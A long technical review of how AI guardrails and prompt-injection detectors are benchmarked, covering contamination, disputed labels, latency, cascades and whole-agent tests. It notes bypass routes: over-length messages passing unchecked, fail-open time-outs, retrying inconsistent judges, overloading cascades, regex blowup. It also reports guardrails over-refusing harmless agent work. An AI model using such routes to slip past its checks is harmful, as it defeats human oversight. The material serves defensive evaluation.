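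The drop still doesn't show that Alibaba trained the model on the public prompts, because the new prompts are a different kind of test. In one example from the study's appendix, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Another example asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Nearly all the errors in these two categories were prompts labeled harmful that the models allowed, so the models were evidently supposed to block both examples. But most people would want an assistant to answer the question about chemicals, and whether to give a late refund depends on the shop's returns policy, which a content filter doesn't have. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but people can agree on a label that would be wrong under a different policy.

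The new set is also small. Young estimates a margin of error of 8.2 points, and wrote the prompts expecting them to be difficult. A direct test for contamination would compare public prompts with new ones of the same kind and difficulty, or search the training data. Young did neither, so the study's evidence for contamination is weak. The results are much better evidence that scores on public benchmarks don't predict performance on a different kind of prompt.

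Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices where people expect new attacks. This seems like poor advice for an agent, because those two models blocked more than a third of the harmless prompts. At that rate, the agent with 10,000 tool results a day would have about 3,400 false alarms.

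### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

A classifier can do worse on new datasets than its test score suggests, even if none of the test prompts were in its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 texts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations as it processed them. The standard procedure, which holds back part of every dataset for testing, gave an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

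No test prompt was in the training data in either case. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a text came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier can label a company's archived emails harmless from their formatting alone. A separate classifier identified the source of a text with 96.6% accuracy. The problem also appeared in five datasets that contain both kinds of text, where the gap was 12.5 points.

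Fomin, who works at the company Zenity, offers an explanation for results such as Qwen3Guard's that is more likely than memorised prompts, though the two can occur together. Only a guardrail's developer can use the method, because leaving out a dataset requires retraining. A buyer can do a similar check by labelling a few hundred texts from its own traffic, which no public benchmark contains.

*GuardNet* reports that a detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on the 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. But protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, and the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are mostly plain requests, for example for a phishing email, with no attempt to override an agent's instructions. An injection detector may be right to let them pass. Before blaming the training data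 for a very low score, a tester should check that the benchmark and the guardrail are meant for the same task.

### A vendor's comparison on borderline cases

Companies that sell guardrails also publish benchmarks. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four commercial products and ranked DKnownAI Guard first. The authors all work at Beijing Caizhi Tech, and DKnownAI Guard is evidently their own product, since they call the other three "competing products" and devote a section to its advantages.

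They sampled 1,018 entries from eight public datasets in which every entry was supposed to be harmful. Human reviewers then labelled each entry again and decided that 852 should be blocked and 166 allowed:

| Product | Harmful entries blocked (of 852) | Harmless entries allowed (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
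| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

DKnownAI Guard classified only one more harmless entry correctly than the AWS product did. With only 166 harmless entries, each percentage in the last column has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the column barely distinguishes the four products. The differences in the other column are larger, at least between the top two products and the bottom two.

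Each harmless entry comes from a dataset of attacks and was once labelled harmful, so it makes sense that all four products blocked between 10% and 15% of these entries. Li and colleagues point out that the rate would be much lower for ordinary text. A buyer who applied the 10% rate to 10,000 tool results a day would expect 1,000 false alarms, which is almost certainly a large overestimate. Conversely, a test on easy harmless text would make every product look better than it is on difficult cases.

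The products also ran at different thresholds. For Azure, any severity above zero counted as a block, while Lakera's detections counted only at the two highest confidence levels. Including Lakera's less confident detections might have raised its recall above DKnownAI Guard's, but with more false alarms. The choice of threshold doesn't explain Azure's low recall, because a higher severity threshold would have lowered it further.

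The labels came from the vendor's own review, and the researchers don't say whether the reviewers had seen any product's verdicts. One of the eight datasets consists of attacks specific to Chinese, which may favor a product from Beijing. The ranking may still be right, but a buyer would want to see it repeated by a group with no commercial interest in the result.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

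Borderline harmless inputs are useful when a benchmark reports results on them separately, as XSTest and OR-Bench do for harmful content. The most relevant set for agents is NotInject, which contains harmless prompts with words common in prompt injections. Such words also appear in everyday emails, and a detector could mistake "please ignore my previous message" for an injection.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) groups the NotInject results by the number of trigger words in each prompt. IBM's Granite model wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The rate rose from zero to 3.54% for Qwen3Guard and from zero to 2.65% for Llama Guard 4. The percentages imply 113 prompts at each level, so Llama Guard 4's 2.65% is only three prompts. But the rate rose for several models, which suggests that they react partly to the words themselves.

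*Safety Reconstructed* also introduces its own guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, which flagged none of the roughly 340 prompts. By the 3/n rule, its true flagging rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.9%. ShieldGemma flagged none either, possibly just because it is lenient. In Young's study, the two ShieldGemma models allowed about 95% of harmless prompts but caught only 32% and 45% of harmful ones.

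*TRACE* (2026), another benchmark, found the reverse. It tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, the reasoning that models write before they answer, and the answers. In all three settings, the ShieldGemma models blocked harmless text far more often than they missed harmful text. The sources don't explain the contradiction, but the datasets differ, and the testers may have used different policies or thresholds.

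Developers can train a guardrail to block fewer harmless prompts. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), researchers at Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences wrote a safety policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, so that the model would have to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their purpose. In the developers' own tests on seven public benchmarks, the smaller of their two models had an average false positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts, while the larger had a false positive rate of 3.5%.

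### Languages other than English

An office assistant may receive email in any language, but much of the published evidence covers only English. Young tested only English and cites earlier studies in which guardrails did consistently worse in other languages. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models took the top places on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets, with scores of 85% and 86%, although the developers had trained them only on English. The developers credit the underlying multilingual language model for this result. But the scores are averages over the 40 datasets, so they don't show how the models did in any particular language.

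HaloGuard claims the best results so far on multilingual benchmarks. Its training data covers 46 languages and includes both harmful and harmless text in each. Without the harmless text, a model might learn to treat any unfamiliar script as a sign of attack and block ordinary email from abroad.

An average across languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. If a guardrail has a recall of 95% in 45 languages and 40% in one, its average is still almost 94%. Sample size is also a problem, since 400 test items divided among 46 languages leave fewer than nine for each. A company whose suppliers write in Vietnamese needs a few hundred labelled texts in Vietnamese to test its guardrail.

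### Disputed labels

Every figure so far depends on the dataset's labels being correct. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, checked the labels of 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest. They chose difficult prompts, ones that a group of classifiers had given a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. For each prompt, new annotators wrote down what the user seemed to want and then judged whether the prompt was harmful. Their labels matched the original ones for 72% of the prompts.

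The annotators also disagreed with each other. On the 225 prompts that more than one person labelled, Ferrao and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. If each annotator calls half of the prompts harmful, p_e is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.55 means they agree on about 78% of prompts. A guardrail that labelled these prompts as well as a typical annotator would score about 78% against another annotator's labels. A much higher score could mean that it had learned one group's labelling habits.

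Easier prompts presumably cause less disagreement over labels, but broader reviews have still found a lot of it. *Protect* (2025), which presents a commercial guardrail, reports that a "teacher" model disagreed with about 21% of the labels in the public datasets the guardrail's developers collected. Many of the original labels came from keyword tagging, though some of the disagreements may be the teacher's mistakes. The reviewers in Li and colleagues' comparison rejected 16% of the labels.

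*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets with conflicting categories and relabelled all the data. It accepted a label automatically only if three language models agreed on both the verdict and the type of harm, which settled 20,133 samples, and used human experts for a second phase. This is more consistent than mixing nine sets of rules, but it can't remove a mistake that all three models share, and it may favour guardrails built on one of those models.

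HaloGuard's developers reviewed the remaining errors in their own tests and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it had apparently missed were harmless prompts with the wrong label. They may be right, given how often other reviewers have rejected such labels. But reviewing only a guardrail's errors can raise its score and never lower it. Some verdicts counted as correct must also have matched wrong labels, and a fair correction would look for those too, then rescore every competitor on the corrected set.

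## Measuring speed, cost and worst-case load

An accurate guardrail can still be too slow or too expensive to run on every tool call. Speed also affects security, because some systems let text through unchecked when the guardrail takes too long to respond. Published timings are hard to compare, mainly because testers time very different things.

### A function, a call and a whole interaction

The smallest unit to time is a single function. A microbenchmark calls the function many thousands of times on a fixed input and calculates the time per call. Rust developers often use Criterion.rs for this. Its introductory guide times a Fibonacci function, and an engineer could time IronClaw's sanitizer in much the same way. Microbenchmarks are good at catching code changes that make a function slower.

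IronClaw's developers don't seem to have published any results from their speed benchmarks. A figure for the sanitizer alone would cover only one of the four stages that outside text passes through in IronClaw's *Prompt injection*. It would also depend on the test text, since the sanitizer has little to rewrite in an email without suspicious phrases. Any latency figure for the policy engine in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit would likewise depend on which steps were timed and what input was used. A program can compare a tool call with a simple rule in memory in well under a millisecond, but that time excludes any classifier or network request that the rule depends on.

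A call to a classifier model takes much longer, and the time depends heavily on how much the model writes before its verdict. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, timed three guardrail models with 8 billion parameters each on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres:

| Model | Time per query | Tokens generated | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
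| Llama Guard 3 | 111 ms | 3.7 | 75.6% |
| CoLaGuard | 342 ms | 12.9 | 83.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 4,408 ms | 289.4 | 83.8% |

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes over four seconds. CoLaGuard, the researchers' own model, learned from the same kind of written reasoning but replaces it with six steps of internal computation. It has the same F1 score and is about 13 times faster. Shrinking GuardReasoner to 3 billion parameters cut its time by only 14%, to 3.8 seconds.

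Users notice the delay to the whole interaction. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* gives this delay for a chatbot that answers questions about a company, tested on 215 interactions:

| Guardrails | Average | Median | 95th percentile | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.93 s | 0.97 s | 75% |
| Content checks on input and output | 1.29 s | 1.31 s | 1.38 s | 83% |
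| The same plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 89% |
| The same plus topic control | 1.44 s | 1.50 s | 1.66 s | 99% |

The 75% in the first row comes from the chatbot's own instructions. NVIDIA describes the total increase as only half a second, but that is 58% of the original average. It also notes that the first guardrail adds the most delay and later ones add little. This is partly because the first step adds two checks, and the output check can't begin until there is an answer to read. Response time at the 95th percentile rose by 0.69 seconds, more than the average did. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, measured on a chatbot that searches documents, not an agent that makes dozens of tool calls.

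A guardrail can add almost no delay if it reuses work that the agent's model does anyway. *NeuroFilter* (2026) describes a filter that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. A run in which nothing was blocked took about 6.03 seconds with or without the filter. When the filter did block something, it was slightly slower than Llama Guard 4, because the agent's 32-billion-parameter model had to process the text first. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and can stop a request before the larger model starts. Attacks are rare, so most users will care more about the speed of runs in which nothing is blocked. The filter needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model through a hosted service usually doesn't have.

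### Warm-up, averages and one request at a time

Artificial Analysis timed the guardrails in its comparison separately from the accuracy tests. The testers sent each guardrail 20 warm-up requests, which they discarded, and then 450 timed requests, 150 from each dataset. They chose the prompts to cover both labels and a range of lengths. They sent one request at a time and measured how long the full answer took.

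Warm-up requests matter because a server is often slow just after it starts, while it loads code onto the GPU and fills its caches. Discarding these requests gives a fair measure of speed for a service that runs all day. It would be misleading for a guardrail that starts only when needed, because the user has to wait for the slow first request.

The published latency figures are averages, which are useful for estimating total delay over many requests but are a poor guide to either typical or slow requests. Suppose a guardrail answers 98 of 100 requests in 50 ms and takes 3 seconds for each of the other two. The average is 109 ms, the median is 50 ms and the p99 is 3 seconds. The median describes a typical request, and the p99 shows how bad the slow ones are. A test with 450 requests is also too small to estimate the p99 reliably, because the estimate would depend on the four or five slowest.

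The testers waited for each answer before sending the next request, so no request had to wait behind another. In a real service, many requests arrive at once, and the server makes some wait or processes several together, either of which can make each one slower. Two guardrails with the same latency on an idle server may therefore differ greatly in throughput, the number of requests they can handle per second. Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should report throughput, but its own latency results can't show how many GPUs a busy company would need or what happens when it has too few.

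For every model except OpenAI's omni-moderation, the times were also measured on the machine that hosted the model, so they omit network delay. A round trip across the Atlantic takes very roughly 70 to 100 ms, about as long as a call to a fast classifier. Omni-moderation is available only as a hosted service, so its times include network delay and any load on OpenAI's servers that day. This makes it look slower on the shared chart than it would on a local machine. The other models ran on NVIDIA's B200-class GPUs, so a company with older hardware should expect longer times.

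### A 100-millisecond limit at Uber

Uber uses a guardrail that checks whether a user's message, or an agent's reply, fits what that agent is for. A ride-booking assistant, for example, shouldn't give medical advice. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how the company chose a model for it. They wanted 90% of calls to take less than 100 ms. Hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't meet this limit consistently because of network and serving delays, so the team compared models that it could run itself:

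| Model | Median latency | Harmless requests approved | Generic attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |

The fastest model would have blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests, making it unusable despite its speed. The model Uber chose has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it is faster than much smaller models. It also approved the largest share of generic attacks, about twice the share Qwen3-VL-30B approved. Uber accepted more missed attacks to save 55 ms and get slightly fewer false alarms. That may be reasonable for a ride-booking assistant, but less so for an agent that can move money.

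These latencies are medians, but the limit applies to the 90th percentile. With a median of 95 ms, more than 10% of calls could well take longer than 100 ms, so the table doesn't show that the chosen model meets the limit. A later load test shows that it does, with a 90th percentile of 57 to 61 ms and a median of 19 to 25 ms on one GPU at 5 to 50 requests per second. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 ms and passed 100 ms at 30 requests per second.

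The median fell from 95 ms to about a quarter of that. Pal and colleagues attribute a reduction of about 30% to their new serving system, which explains only part of the difference. The two tests probably timed different things, since the load test excludes the network and the rest of the application.

The guardrail is fast largely because its output is short and most of its input is the same for every request. The model generates a single token, "allow" or "block", so nearly all the time goes into processing the input. About 93% of the input tokens are shared instructions and policy text. The server processes this part once and stores the result, and then has to process only the new message.

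### From one check to forty tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls in a task, and a guardrail checks both the call and its result. If each check takes 95 ms and the agent waits for it, then:

40 × 2 × 0.095 s = 7.6 s

This is a hypothetical sum, because Uber's guardrail doesn't check tool calls. At the load test's median of 25 ms, the total would be 2 seconds. With the times that Sai and colleagues measured, 80 checks would take about 9 seconds with Llama Guard 3, 27 seconds with CoLaGuard and almost six minutes with GuardReasoner. (Strictly, only averages add up in this way. The sum of 80 medians can be well below the real total if a few checks are very slow.)

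A 7.6-second delay probably won't bother a user who gives an agent a half-hour programming task, but it will bother a customer waiting on the phone while an agent looks up a booking. Running the check in parallel, as OpenAI's toolkit does for user input, hides the delay, but the result may come too late. Artificial Analysis points out that the delay from output checks is harder to hide, because the product may have to hold back text that is already finished.

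Rare delays become common in long tasks. By definition, 1% of checks take longer than the p99. If slow checks occur independently, the chance that a task with 80 checks includes at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55%

More than half of such tasks would include a delay that affects only one in a hundred calls in a single-call benchmark. In practice, slow checks tend to cluster when the server is busy, so fewer tasks would have one, but some would have several.

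Checks can also slow down as the task goes on. Rapidflare, a company that builds agents for other businesses, gives its classifier the full conversation history so that it can detect attacks spread over several messages. If each of 80 checks adds 500 tokens to the history, the last check reads 40,000 tokens, and all of them together read:

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 80) = 1,620,000 tokens

Reading only the newest text each time would take 40,000 tokens in total. Storing the processed history between checks, as Uber's server does with its shared instructions, avoids most of the extra work. A test with short single messages would not show this growth.

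### Cascades

Developers can reduce the cost with a cascade, which runs a cheap filter first and sends only the uncertain cases to an expensive model. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026), a study of filters for large document collections, describes the usual form, which has two thresholds. The cheap filter scores each item, accepts those above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and forwards the rest.

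*StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on rogue agents, calculates the savings for a cascade that examines each step an agent takes. The first stage consists of regular expressions, and the second is a language model that costs $0.0003 per step. If α is the share of steps that the first stage forwards, then:

cost per step = α × $0.0003

The regular expressions settled 74.2% of the steps, so α was 25.8%. Checking 1,000 steps cost about 8 cents instead of 30. The formula leaves out the cost of the first stage, which is close to zero for pattern matching.

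The saving doesn't show how many rogue steps the first stage let through. When the share of rogue steps rose from 1% to 20%, α rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. If nothing else changed, this implies that the first stage forwarded about 25% of ordinary steps and 34% of rogue ones. It therefore decided about two thirds of the rogue steps itself, correctly or not. The small change in α, which *StepShield* presents as a sign that the savings are robust, also means that the first stage was not much more likely to forward a rogue step than an ordinary one.

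A cascade catches a harmful item if the first stage blocks it, or forwards it and the second stage blocks it. Let b be the share of harmful items that the first stage blocks, e the share it forwards and r the second stage's recall on those:

recall = b + e × r

Suppose the first stage blocks 30% of harmful emails, forwards 60% and allows 10%, and the second stage catches 90% of what it receives. The cascade then has a recall of 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 84%. Improving the second stage cannot raise this above 90%, because it never receives the emails that the first stage allowed. Anthropic's two-stage judge for Claude Code is limited in the same way.

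The choice of reference can also hide missed cases. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* treats the expensive model's output for each document as the correct answer. This measures how closely the cascade matches that model, which is useful for someone trying to save money. But as with differential testing, agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right.

A cascade can cut the average time without speeding up the slowest requests. If the first stage takes 1 ms and forwards 25.8% of requests (α) to a second stage that takes 500 ms, the median is 1 ms and the average is 130 ms. The p99 is still 501 ms because more than 1% of requests reach the second stage. A cascade improves the p99 only if it forwards fewer than 1% of requests.

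According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both protect their models with cascades. Probes, which are small classifiers that run on a model's activations, check each case first and pass suspicious ones to a language model. Anthropic's cascade checks the question and answer together, while Google DeepMind's checks only the input. Google DeepMind worked on cyberattacks, a difficult area, and found that existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

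Running two stages also takes more engineering. Pal and colleagues tried a cascade that compared each message with stored examples and sent unclear cases to a language model. They rated its accuracy as high but chose the language model alone, because the cascade needed a working model as well as an up-to-date collection of examples for every agent.

### Patterns whose matching time explodes

Pattern filters are usually the fastest guardrails, but one badly written regular expression can take hours on a short text. Python, Java and JavaScript normally match patterns by backtracking. The program tries one way to fit the pattern to the text and, if that fails, returns to its last choice and tries another. A textbook example is the pattern `^(a+)+$`, which matches any text made up of groups of the letter "a". Given thirty a's followed by a "b", a simple backtracking program will fail only after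 it has tried every way of dividing the a's into groups. There is either a boundary or no boundary after each "a" except the last, so the number of ways is:

2²⁹ ≈ 537 million

At 100 million attempts per second, this takes about five seconds. Each additional "a" doubles the time, so a single 41-character message containing forty a's could occupy the filter for about an hour and a half.

Linear-time matching avoids the problem. The program reads each character once and keeps a list of all the places in the pattern that the text so far could have reached. Two groupings that lead to the same place become one entry in the list. For a pattern with m places and a text of n characters, a search takes at most about m × n steps. With five places and 31 characters, that is 155 steps instead of 537 million. However, programs that match this way can't support some pattern features, such as requiring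 a later part of the text to repeat an earlier one.

Rust's usual library for regular expressions runs in linear time, and so does the Aho-Corasick algorithm that several leak detectors use for fixed strings. IronClaw and ZeptoClaw are therefore probably safe from this kind of blowup in running time. But the protection comes from the library, so a pattern that is harmless in a Rust assistant could become dangerous if a developer copied it unchanged into a Python or JavaScript program.

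A speed benchmark with ordinary emails wouldn't reveal the danger, because slow inputs are rare and look odd. A fuzzer with a short time limit has a better chance of finding one. Engineers can also run the filter on the same kind of text at increasing lengths. If doubling the length doubles the time, matching is probably linear for that text. If the time quadruples, a text 100 times as long will take 10,000 times as much time. Even linear time can be too slow, since a tool result can be a whole book.

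### Input limits, time-outs and overload

Developers often limit the length of a guardrail's input. Uber's limit is 4,096 tokens. In a sample of 23,738 prompts from production, 2.1% were longer, and the server rejected them before they reached the GPU. This keeps long prompts from delaying other requests, but the agent must then either refuse them or handle them unchecked. If it refuses them, about one user request in fifty fails because of its length. Pal and colleagues report that the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of requests in production, evidently without counting these rejections. If the agent handles them unchecked, anyone can bypass the guardrail by writing a message that exceeds the limit.

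Truncation creates a similar gap if the guardrail scans only the first part of a document and the agent receives all of it. To be safe, the agent's model should receive only text that the guardrail has scanned. ZeptoClaw follows this rule because it shortens text before running the other checks. A harness can test the rule by placing a harmless marker at a random position in a long text and asserting that any marker in the agent's input was also in the guardrail's input. Splitting a long document into pieces keeps all of it, but the pieces should overlap because a suspicious sentence may look harmless when split in two.

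A time-out limits how long the agent waits for a verdict. Rapidflare lets a query through if its safety check times out, and so does Microsoft's hosted filter. Slow checks therefore lower the guardrail's recall. If the time-out equals the p99 latency, 1% of checks never produce a verdict, and a guardrail with a recall of 95% catches about 94% of attacks. The loss grows quickly when the server is busy. In Uber's load test at 50 requests per second, a 100 ms time-out would have cut off slightly more than 1% of calls. If the guardrail instead blocks whenever a check times out, a 1% time-out rate would give a task with 80 checks about a 55% chance of at least one false stop.

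Overload makes time-outs common. For a server that handles one request at a time, with requests arriving at random and varying in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average total time:

T = s / (1 − λs)

Here s is the average processing time and λ is the number of requests per second. With s = 20 ms, the server can handle at most 50 requests per second. The average response time, including waiting in the queue, is 40 ms at 25 requests per second, 200 ms at 45 and 1 second at 49. Above 50, the queue keeps growing until requests time out or the server rejects them.

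GPU servers process several requests together, so their times don't follow this formula exactly, but they also slow down sharply near their limit. Uber's test stopped at 50 requests per second, when the GPU was less than 65% busy. It showed that the guardrail is fast at normal loads, but not at what load it fails. A worst-case load test would keep raising the rate until the guardrail missed its time limit, and record how many texts then passed without a verdict.

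A cascade can overload in a way that a test at average load won't show. If the second stage has capacity for only the usual 25.8% of items, a burst of items that the first stage can't settle will give it almost four times its normal load. Such a burst can come from an attack or from ordinary use. For example, a company that starts trading in a new country may suddenly receive thousands of emails in a language that the first stage handles badly. Per-user request limits help against a single heavy sender. A developer can also set the failure rule separately for each tool, so that during an overload the agent can still look up a calendar but can't send email or delete files without a verdict.

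## Testing the guardrail inside a running agent

A guardrail that catches 95% of attacks in a detection benchmark may stop a much smaller share of attacks on a real agent, and the share of harmless tasks it ruins may be much higher than its false positive rate. To measure these effects, testers have to run the whole agent, with its tools and guardrail, on complete tasks.

### Why a component's score does not carry over

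A guardrail can stop only the actions that reach it. If c is the share of harmful actions that pass through the guardrail and r is its recall on them, then:

share of harmful actions stopped = c × r

Suppose a guardrail's recall is 95%, but a fifth of the agent's harmful actions happen inside scripts that the guardrail never inspects. The guardrail then stops 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the harmful actions. A detection benchmark measures only recall, because the tester gives every item directly to the guardrail.

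Harm can also build up over several steps that each look ordinary. An office assistant might summarise a salary file for the finance director, save the summary in a project folder, and later email the folder to a supplier who asked for the project documents. A guardrail that judges one call at a time has no grounds to block any of these steps. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in companies, therefore reports separate results for risks that are visible locally, risks that an action reveals, and risks that depend on the state of the system. A single average could hide a complete failure on the state-dependent risks.

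A block also changes what the agent does next. Ideally, the agent fixes the problem and carries on. *EMBGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for household robots, includes written trajectories in which the robot first removes a hazard and then finishes its original task. But an agent can instead give up or submit the same call again.

A second attempt matters because some judges are inconsistent. For Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, engineers ran a judge model called FlowJudge three times on about 13,000 tool calls. The agreement between any two runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.26 or 0.27. (FlowJudge's developers did not design it to check tool calls, and its best F1 score was 0.50.) If a judge blocks a harmful call 90% of the time and every attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is:

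1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A benchmark that submits each call once would report a miss rate of 10%.

### Measures for whole tasks

Testers run the agent on some tasks that involve an attack or another risk and on some harmless ones, and calculate three rates:

attack success rate = attacked runs in which the harm occurs / all attacked runs

task completion rate = harmless tasks that the agent completes / all harmless tasks

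rate of wrongly stopped tasks = harmless tasks in which the guardrail intervenes / all harmless tasks

The oracle is often simpler for a running agent than in a detection benchmark. A program can check the assistant's "sent" folder to see whether a contract went to the wrong address, whereas deciding whether an email is manipulative takes judgement.

*LatentRiskBench* uses its own version of each rate. "Residual risk" is the share of risky trajectories that still end in a policy violation after the guardrail's decision. The benchmark's false positive rate counts any response to a harmless trajectory other than "allow", so a rewritten action or a request for human approval counts as much as a block. This definition is strict, but it makes guardrails with different sets of verdicts easier to compare.

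A wrongly stopped task may still succeed if the user approves the action, and agents fail at many tasks even without a guardrail. The completion rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with the same agent's rate without the guardrail.

*AgentGuard* (2026) compares the programming agent Claude Code with and without the guardrail on 100 tasks. With the guardrail on, the share of adversarial steps that the agent handled correctly rose from 25.0% to 62.7%, but completion of the harmless work fell from 49% to 42%. The guardrail refused too much in 58 of 300 cases, or 19.3%. Completion fell by only 7 points, probably because the agent would have failed at about half of the refused work anyway. For an agent that completes 95% of its tasks, the same refusals could lower completion by almost 19 points.

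When a guardrail intervenes also matters. *ATBench* (2026) scores guardrails on one verdict per finished trajectory, so a guardrail can get a perfect score by recognising leaks that have already happened. *DreamGuard* (2026) also measures timing, as the share of unsafe trajectories in which the guardrail first intervenes strictly before the first hazardous step. Taken literally, this measure gives no credit to a guardrail that blocks the hazardous call itself, even though the block prevents the harm. It also gives a nearly perfect score to a guardrail that interrupts every task at the first step, so it is useful only together with a false positive rate.

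### False alarms over forty checks

Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, a task involves 40 checks, and any false alarm stops the task. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks that the guardrail stops is:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

For this share to stay below 1%, the false positive rate per check would have to be about 0.025%, or one false alarm in 4,000 actions. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 12,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to show that a guardrail is that good, and few published benchmarks contain that many.

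In practice the errors are not independent, because a guardrail that misreads one action will probably misread similar ones. The average number of false alarms per task stays at 40 × 0.005 = 0.2, but they may fall on many tasks or on few:

| How the false alarms fall | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|
| Within a task, either every check raises one or none does | 0.5% |
| Only 5% of tasks are affected, and each check there has a 10% chance of a false alarm | 4.9% |
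| Every check is independent | 18% |
| No task ever has more than one | 20% |

The 18% figure is therefore close to the worst case. But strongly correlated false alarms can leave the agent almost unable to do one kind of work. If the false alarms are confined to 5% of tasks, the guardrail stops almost 99% of those tasks.

*Agent MechSuits* (2026) describes such clusters in the errors of a guardrail called AGrail. Most of them were false alarms, and the largest groups concerned harmless log analysis, file listing and deletion of particular files. A system administrator would be much worse off with this guardrail than someone who uses an agent to book travel. *StepGuard* (2026) tries to prevent such errors in training by matching each harmful trajectory with a harmless one that uses the same tools. Testers can reveal the problem by reporting false alarms separately for each kind of task.

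Correlation affects misses as well. If a harmful task has three harmful steps and the guardrail has a 70% chance of catching each, it catches at least one 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97% of the time when the errors are independent. If the misses share a cause, so that the guardrail catches either all three steps or none, the figure stays at 70%.

### TraceSafe-Bench and recorded trajectories

Running whole agents is slow, and the same agent may take a different route each time. Recorded trajectories are a compromise, since they give the guardrail realistic input that never changes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, built a benchmark of more than 1,000 of them, called TraceSafe-Bench, in three steps:

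1. Five language models worked through tasks from a public benchmark for tool calls. The researchers kept only the runs in which every call was correct.
2. For each step of a run, they checked which kinds of fault could plausibly occur there.
3. A program inserted one fault and cut the trajectory off at that point, before the unsafe call could run.

The benchmark has 12 risk categories: two kinds of prompt injection, three of privacy leak, five of hallucination (such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist) and two of inconsistent tool descriptions. The agent never receives the guardrail's verdict, so the benchmark measures only the guardrail, not how an agent would react to a block.

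Chen and colleagues tested 13 general language models, which they instructed to act as guardrails, and 7 specialised guardrails. When the models had to answer "safe" or "unsafe" without any definition of the risks, most did little better than guessing:

| Model | Harmful trajectories flagged | Harmless trajectories allowed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 53% | 65% | 59% |
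| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 73% | 39% | 56% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (general) | 99% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 (specialised) | 14% | 98% | 56% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (specialised) | 7% | 99% | 53% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns, so a guardrail that flags everything gets 50%. The first column averages Chen and colleagues' scores for the 12 categories. Their summary figures for the specialised guardrails are higher (19% for Llama Guard 3), apparently because those averages include the harmless trajectories.

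Most of the general models flagged nearly everything, and the downloadable specialised guardrails allowed nearly everything. The specialised guardrails' results are partly understandable, because seven of the 12 risk categories are hallucinations and faulty tool descriptions, which a filter for harmful content would not be expected to flag unless somebody defines them as unsafe. Asking the model to choose one of five categories (harmless or one of the four groups of risk) raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-14B from about 51% to 84%, the best result in the study. With all 12 risks as separate options, the same model's balanced accuracy fell to 60%.

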